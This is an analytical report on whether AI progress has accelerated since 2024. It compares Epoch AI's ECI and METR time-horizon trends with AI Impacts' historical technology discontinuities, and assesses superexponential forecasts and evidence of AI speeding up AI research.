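This could mean that GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that the rest of the industry needed a year to catch up, which would make 2023 look too slow and 2024 too fast. Or the underlying pace may have increased in early 2024 for reasons unconnected with reasoning models, such as the computing power that companies bought in 2023. The bend found by search, in April, fits the second explanation, as does the timing of the boom in chip sales. The ECI has only ten non-reasoning records, too few to show which explanation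 is right. The acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and it is safer to credit them with a good part of it than with all of it.

### METR's doubling times

METR originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has doubled faster over shorter, more recent periods. The table gives METR's estimates using the original tasks and using the larger set from January 2026. For the larger set, the full-period figure uses old estimates for models from before 2023. The last column converts the newer estimates into growth per year.

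| Period | Original tasks | Newer tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The evidence for an acceleration was weak on the original tasks. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time was 162 to 223 days for the full period and 129 to 211 days for the period since 2023, so the two doubling times could easily have been the same. With the newer tasks, the interval since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, just below the range for the full period. Much of the evidence for faster growth in this series therefore depends on a change of tasks. METR thinks the newer tasks are better, but that they probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

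The 89-day figure is the least certain. METR published no interval for it, it is based on the fewest models, and it leaves out the flat year of 2023. METR later corrected a calculation mistake, which lowered some recent horizons, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer than those in the table.

The ECI gives a rough check. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to one doubling. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, or about 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's estimate for the period since 2023. The non-reasoning trend of 6 points a year would be a doubling every ten months.

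Growth rates also change less than the horizons themselves when analysts treat the human completion times differently. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and for the attempts in which people failed. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The analysis could not test for an error that grows with difficulty. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the growth in horizons would look slower than it was.

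In its March 2025 paper, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data much better than hyperbolic growth did. This need not conflict with Epoch AI's tests, because METR compared only smooth curves, none of which allowed for a break. Its data also ended only six months after the first reasoning models came out, when a change in slope would have been hard to see.

### Mathematics and programming

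Epoch AI warned that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning needs many quick checks, and automating them lets developers train a model on millions of problems without asking a person to mark the answers. Choosing a research topic or judging an argument is much harder to check automatically, and progress on such tasks may not have sped up at all.

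Recent tests show that models are weaker at such work. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. One task was to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

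These results measure how good the models are now, but Epoch AI's warning is about how fast they have been improving. Models can do poorly on tasks that require judgement and still have improved faster since 2024 than before. To rule that out, we would need scores on the same open-ended tasks from 2022 or 2023, and hardly any exist. METR found exponential growth in horizons in several fields outside software, although the lengths of those horizons differed widely. This is evidence that progress extends beyond programming, but it does not show whether the pace changed.

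Even among fields that are easy to check, different models lead. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166. Its math results matched a score of 170, while its software engineering results matched a score of 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small compared with the roughly 25 points between GPT-6 Astra and the best models of early 2025, so the general trend does not depend much on which field one picks.

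Data from inside AI companies may be a better guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons projected from the ECI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

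The gap in level is believable, since benchmark tasks are tidier and more self-contained than real projects. The slower growth is less certain. Four months is a short period, and employees tend to hand over harder work as their tools improve, which would hold down the success rate even while the models got better. The comparison also uses projected horizons rather than METR's measurements. Still, AI's usefulness to a company may not be doubling every four months.

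### Steady at the faster rate, or still speeding up?

The ECI frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI's scores rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 eleven months later, a rate of 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 ten months after that, a rate of 14.9. If progress had kept accelerating, the second rate should have been clearly higher.

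The records curve faintly upward relative to the line. Five of the six records from June 2025 to February 2026 are slightly below it, and the last three, from March to June 2026, are slightly above it. But the curve could easily be chance, because no record is much more than 2 points from the line and the confidence interval for a single recent model is about 6 points wide.

Newer models have not strengthened it. The fitted line ends in June. If extended, it would reach 166.4 at the start of October and 168.3 by 19 November, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 165 to 174 on the later date. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is close to the trend's prediction for early autumn. The scores come from different versions of the index, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by about a point between versions though the model had not changed, so a difference of a point or two from the line means little.

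The time horizon data support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These results are on METR's new tasks, which extend past the old 16-hour limit. The new doubling time is about 110 days, between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Most of the speedup from the original doubling time of seven months had already happened by the end of 2025.

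If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about three doublings longer than METR's estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Three doublings in less than a year also fit a doubling time of four months or slightly less. This is only a consistency check, because the tasks changed in between and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was very uncertain.

The best evidence of a further speed-up comes from a different test. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do when it has to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. It puts the model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. From data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected such horizons to pass about 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade, so GPT-6 Astra was years early. The estimate is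 rough because the model solved nearly all of the available problems, and it covers only one model. But it suggests that recent gains go beyond letting models think for longer, and a second model at this level would be good evidence of another break.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that the faster rate is temporary. It attributes the change since 2024 to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which started from a small share of developers' computing budgets. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow much faster than total spending only until it made up a large part of the total, so the post expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the slowdown had not yet appeared in the time horizon, which was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

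## How large are AI's jumps beside those of other technologies?

The first reasoning models raised AI capability abruptly, and progress stayed faster afterwards. One slow year is a poor standard for what counts as sudden, even though the change looks dramatic next to the standstill of 2023. Records for ships, bridges and explosives go back centuries. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) collects sudden advances from such records and expresses the size of each in years, so that a ship and a computer program can be compared on the same scale.

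### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity, in this sense, is an advance far ahead of the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years by which it came early. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

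discontinuity = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

For exponential growth, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. If a quantity that used to double every ten years grows eightfold in one year, it has doubled three times. That is 30 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 29 years.

Because the measure subtracts the time that actually passed, catching up to the expected trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing happens for a century and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. Metrics that start from zero need separate treatment, because the first roller coaster, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of roller coasters.

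The earlier rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch the researchers regard as the current trend. They assume the trend is a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow some other curve. When progress speeds up, they usually wait for the third point before starting a new trend, so it takes two jumps in a row to change the forecast. They test a point only if at least two others come before it.

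AI Impacts reports discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and calls those of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judges, without a statistical test, whether the new point clearly departs from an established trend, and only discontinuities that do count as robust. If the data are sparse or erratic, a point can be decades away from the best guess without being surprising.

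### Ten very large jumps

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Twenty trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps but judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen were both robust and large, and they came from ten events, which Grace (2020) described one by one in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

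| Event | Year | Measure | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
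| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Grace (2015) pointed out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. The estimate that this jump equalled 7,000 years of earlier progress assumes exponential growth since the invention of gunpowder. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also tried a linear trend and an exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder, and still got more than 3,000 years.

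But AI Impacts found that the atomic bomb brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, not counting development, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT doesn't include the rest of a conventional bomb.

There is an economic reason to expect value for money to improve more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed a certain speed. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities), manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but the new gun would cost so much more that its value for money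 would hardly change.

The telegraph's place in the table also depends on the choice of measure. Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours and failed after six weeks. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* used a message of 140 characters, a length the researchers called somewhat arbitrary. Grace calculated that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of information a system carries by the distance and found no jump of ten years between 1840 and 2015.

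The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years ahead of ocean liners if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a short distance. Aircraft grew steadily faster over the next 16 years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, all that improvement entered the record at once. A benchmark that gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide progress in AI in the same way.

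### Famous advances that were not jumps

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, won the annual ImageNet competition and helped to start the current era of AI. It mislabelled 16.4 per cent of the images, while no team in the previous two years had got below 25 per cent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend when progress is measured by the raw error rate, four years by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. There had been only two earlier competitions, too few to determine which scale was right.

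Chess programs improved even more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings that a Swedish association produced by playing programs against one another on standard hardware. The largest jump from 1984 to 2018 was four years' worth of progress, in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same time. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 to enormous publicity, but there is no comparable jump in the ratings around that year.

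Penicillin did not produce a ten-year jump in progress in reducing American syphilis deaths either. A technology's fame is therefore weak evidence that it made a technical jump. ChatGPT fits this pattern because it drew public attention to AI without setting a new record for capability.

### Why these rates are too high for an ordinary trend

Just over half the trends contained a jump of at least ten years, but AI Impacts had deliberately looked for trends with jumps. Its researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good ones and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then favoured cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. The rates are therefore a loose upper bound for technology in general. They could also be too low, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed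 jumps outside that period.

These rates are even harder to apply to AI, because the result depends on whether one counts years or records. AI Impacts found about one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend, and 1.4 per cent of new data points were such jumps. The ECI frontier had 17 new records in the 39 months after GPT-4's release. The rate per year implies a 0.3 per cent chance of a large robust jump in that time, while the rate per record implies about 21 per cent. Neither is a good forecast. Shipbuilding records were often decades apart, so ships had more time to improve between records than AI models do.

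The kind of measure may be a better guide. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from product performance, which is closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in features had 73 of the 88 jumps, while the six trends in performance had two, neither large. An index of how well AI models do on many different tasks is more like a measure of performance, but six trends are a small sample.

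### How early was o1-mini?

On the ECI, the frontier score rose from 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024) to 136.6 (OpenAI's o1-mini, 12 September 2024), a gain of 6.6 points in 0.23 years. How far ahead of trend this gain came depends on the estimated rate of earlier progress, and Epoch AI's scores support at least three estimates of that rate.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Discontinuity |
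|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| All record-setting non-reasoning models | 6 | 0.9 years |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 0.35 years |

The rate of 3 points a year follows AI Impacts' rule most closely, because it is the average over the whole series before o1-mini. The rate of 6 comes from a line that includes models released as late as February 2025, so nobody could have calculated it in September 2024. The rate of 11.4 covers less than four months, but a researcher could defend it by arguing that a flat trend had turned steep in February 2024.

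The score is also uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for o1-mini is 133.0 to 138.0, which at 3 points a year means a discontinuity of 0.8 to 2.4 years. On any of these assumptions, o1-mini's discontinuity is far short of ten years and in the same range as those of AlexNet and the chess programs of 2008.

However, a ten-year threshold is a strange test for a series that was only 15 months old. With a trend of 3 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to pass, a gain eight times as large as all the progress since GPT-4. The frontier reached that level in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 Pro. A model with that score in September 2024 would have astonished people in the field, yet it would have been only 19 months ahead of the actual frontier.

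Measuring jumps in years of previous progress also makes small advances in slow fields look large. The warship Hibernia of 1804 counts as a 25-year discontinuity in tonnage, though it was only 8 per cent bigger than the previous record holder. o1-mini's gain corresponds to tasks two and a half times as long, if 5 ECI points roughly equal one doubling of the time horizon. The lack of a ten-year jump is therefore good evidence that reasoning models were not an advance on the scale of the atomic bomb, but it is poor evidence that they changed little.

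Lowering the threshold to a year or two would suit AI's pace better, but with so few data points, an ordinary fluctuation can look like that much progress. Only five records on the standard ECI came before o1-mini, and nearly all the progress between them fell in the last four months of that span. By AI Impacts' standards, o1-mini's jump would probably not count as robust, whatever its size.

### Changes in pace

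Technologies also differ in how much they speed up. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for this temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year when physicists discovered a new class of ceramic superconductors in 1986. It went from 35 kelvin that year to 93 in 1987, a gain that would have taken 141 years at the old rate. It then kept climbing, at 5.7 kelvin a year according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

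Airspeed records followed a similar pattern in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the previous trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the average gain then rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year, measured up to 1965. The table adds two more cases from the main investigation.

| Series | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
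|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 |
| Airspeed records | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Book production in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |
| ECI frontier | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |

The speed-up in AI is much smaller than those that followed the jet engine and the new ceramics, and about as large as the change in book production after the printing press. With the 3 points a year before o1-mini as the earlier rate, the ratio for AI rises to nearly 5, which is still below the three largest.

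These ratios are only loosely comparable, because speeds and temperatures are measured in ordinary units, whereas an ECI point is closer to a fixed fraction of a doubling. AI would look much more like the jets if it were measured by its time horizon in hours. The comparison with books is the fairest of the four, because it also uses doubling times.

Jumps and changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened after o1-mini.

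### Which curve?

All these calculations assume a shape for the earlier trend, and the wrong shape can create jumps. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps of more than ten years, if one assumes linear growth up to 1804 and exponential growth after that. The largest was 77 years, for the iron-hulled Warrior of 1860. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* also fitted a hyperbolic curve:

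tonnage = (1/(c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative, so the expression in the inner brackets shrinks over time. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. Measured against this curve, no ship is more than ten years early, and Warrior's discontinuity falls to nine years.

Part of this result is automatic. The hyperbola predicts ships of every size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1860 cannot be more than about nine years early, however large it is. The Great Eastern, a passenger ship launched in 1858, is about 400 years early on the exponential trend but 11 on the hyperbola, the most that the curve allows. The limit is looser for earlier ships. The Queen of 1839 could have been up to 30 years early on the hyperbola but was less than ten, compared with 41 on the exponential trend. The hyperbola therefore describes the growth of warships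 before the 1850s better than the exponential trend does, although the researchers chose its formula after looking at the data.

The curve was useless as a forecast because it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869, and no ship was longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. A curve that accelerates fast enough can fit almost any jump, which is a good reason for AI Impacts to prefer simple trends. But measured against a simple trend, real acceleration will look like a series of jumps. For AI, smoothly accelerating curves predict recent scores about as well as a break does, so we cannot yet tell from the data whether the greater risk is missing a real jump or mistaking acceleration for one.

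We can also measure a jump without choosing a trend curve, by timing how long others take to match it. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the Great Eastern about 40 years ahead in length by this method. That is a tenth of the figure for tonnage on the exponential trend, though length and tonnage are different measures. For o1-mini, the natural comparison is with non-reasoning models, and the first of these to beat its score was GPT-4.5, which reached 137.6 in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini's release. That gap may understate o1-mini's lead, because by then developers could use what they had learned from reasoning models to improve non-reasoning ones.

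## How are claims of extreme acceleration argued, and do they hold?

AI models have improved faster since 2024 than before, and the new pace has been roughly steady. People who speak of extreme acceleration usually expect the pace itself to keep rising, perhaps until years of progress fit into months. Some extrapolate a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, some argue that AI now helps to build better AI, and others point to feats that few expected so soon, such as the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

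### A curve that becomes infinite

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made famous a curve showing METR's time horizon growing superexponentially. In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings then last 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to only 4/0.1 = 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite. After t months, it has grown by a factor of

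(1 − t/40)^(−6.58)

where 6.58 is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. This is hyperbolic growth. The table shows what happens with other rates of shrinkage, always starting from a four-month doubling.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Growth after 1 year | Growth after 2 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0-fold | 64-fold | never |
| 5% | 9.0-fold | 124-fold | 80 months |
| 10% | 10.4-fold | 415-fold | 40 months |
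| 15% | 12.8-fold | 18,400-fold | 27 months |

After one year, the curve that becomes infinite in month 40 is only 30 per cent above ordinary exponential growth. This gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in a single time horizon, since METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. A trend through many models is more precise, but errors in the human completion times for the longest tasks also affect it.

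A second year of data would help a great deal if METR had tasks long enough to measure the gap, which would by then be more than sixfold. But only 16 months would remain before the predicted infinity.

The predicted date also depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the last, which is the number the data determine least well. Shrinkage of 5 per cent and shrinkage of 15 per cent produce fairly similar growth in the first year, but the dates at which they reach infinity are more than four years apart. Time-horizon data can rule out the most extreme versions. If each doubling since early 2024 had taken 30 per cent less time than the last, the curve would have become infinite in 2025. The data can't yet distinguish steady growth at the new rate from mild shrinkage, which would be enough to support the argument.

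A model has an infinite time horizon if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, which may not require unlimited ability. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a month-long software project can be split among several people fairly well, while an hour of debugging can't. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle far larger projects, with some copies managing and others doing the parts. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

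If it did work, METR's curve would bend sharply upwards even though the models' skill at each piece kept improving at the same pace. The bend would come from measuring difficulty by how long one person would need working alone. A colleague of Cotra's suggested using the time a large team would need instead, which grows more slowly with the size of the project.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who use these curves in their forecasts, acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that the choice leads to vastly different predictions. They had also found it unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding.

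### How the forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project checked their own scenario ten months after publishing it. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent using data up to July 2026. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The top score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent.

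An error in the famous published graph complicates the comparison for time horizons. Horizons at 80 per cent reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's superexponential model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph. The model therefore passed its first test, but the test was not very hard, since an exponential curve starting at a similar rate would have given nearly the same prediction for the first ten months.

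Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too low. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later, and METR put its horizon at around 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but noted that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

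The revised guess now looks no better than the original. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is close to the 80th percentile of the January forecast and far below 100 hours, although METR's tasks have changed since then. Cotra's January figure was low because she gave heavy weight to the slow trend since 2019. Steady doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 would have predicted about 50 hours by the end of 2026. Her underestimate is therefore good evidence that growth was faster than the long-run average, but it is no evidence that doubling times were still getting shorter.

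Forecasters in general have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The predictions that were furthest below actual progress came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions. AI experts' predictions were also too low, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. These results are evidence against the idea that enthusiasm about AI always exceeds actual progress. But they don't show that progress accelerated, because people often underestimate even steady exponential growth.

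Forecasts can also move without any change in AI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. New models were part of the reason for the change, but so were METR's switch to a new set of tasks and Kokotajlo's decision to cut the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one.

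### When would a feedback loop run away?

The usual explanation for a shrinking doubling time is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so using AI to improve AI doesn't necessarily make progress speed up. Suppose each doubling of AI capability requires 40 per cent more research than the one before. Doublings will come faster only if each one raises the rate of research by more than 40 per cent.

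| Rise in research output | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4/1.2 = 1.17 times as long |
| 40% | 1.4/1.4 = the same |
| 56% | 1.4/1.56 = 0.9 times as long |

The last row produces the curve that becomes infinite after 40 months. In the first row, AI helps improve itself, but progress still slows down. So evidence that AI makes researchers more productive does not establish that progress will accelerate without limit.

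AI companies also raise research output by buying more chips. If better AI raises output by 20 per cent and extra chips raise it by a further 30 per cent, output is 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times what it was, and doublings get shorter for as long as chip purchases continue at that rate. When purchases level off, only the 20 per cent gain from AI remains and progress slows. A company could therefore see several years of real acceleration, partly due to AI, even if the feedback loop from better AI to faster research is too weak to sustain it alone.

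Ramez Naam thinks this is roughly the present situation. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. He still expected extremely fast progress, and said he could be wrong because forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. His estimate assumes that returns to research will keep diminishing as they have so far, but a new method could change that as abruptly as reasoning models changed the trend in 2024.

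Even very good AI tools have a limited effect if they help with only some of the work. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. When half the work is coding and AI makes it ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Instant coding would raise this only to 2. Kwa applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's rapidly growing code output. If other work is a strict bottleneck, there is a ceiling on how much useful code a faster programmer can add, and a much larger increase probably includes code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

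### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its median researcher used coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and across the research organisation agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown considerably.

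These figures mostly measure activity. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than the figures suggested, because people spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. OpenAI has a commercial interest in appearing to advance quickly, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down at about the same time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

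The November sequel to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, has better evidence on results. In October, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher's daily use of agents had reached $2,400, about four times the August figure. Spending on agents was growing much faster than their success rate, which is expected if each further improvement costs more.

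The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

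The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

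Part of the increase could also come from Anthropic catching up. Anthropic held the ECI record in March 2024, when METR's baseline period began, but OpenAI was ahead by the autumn of 2025, when that period ended, and Anthropic had regained the lead by June 2026. A company that falls behind and then regains the lead will show slow progress followed by fast progress, even if the industry's frontier moves at a constant speed. Epoch AI's public index is consistent with this explanation, since its frontier has advanced in a straight line since September 2024. It doesn't refute METR's result, because the two indices use different data and METR also saw internal evidence.

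*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

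Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (If progress is 90 per cent faster and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) They all now expected that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

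Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, then only three months old, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to an AI-driven speed-up that large by November 2026. A probability that low could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. The forecasters mainly revised the model, although METR's measurement had a wide interval and the 80 per cent figure was a guess. If AI accounted for only half of a 1.4-fold acceleration, the factor would be 1.2 instead of 1.7.

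Several other prominent people also shortened their forecasts, as Mowshowitz (2026) described in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Since they were reacting to the same assessment, their agreement adds little evidence. A second measurement with a clearly higher ratio, perhaps in mid-2027, would be better evidence of a runaway loop, because a single doubling of the pace changes the slope once, and a runaway loop requires the pace to keep increasing.

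### How much faster do programmers work?

METR has also tested the first step in the loop, whether better tools make people more productive. In early 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

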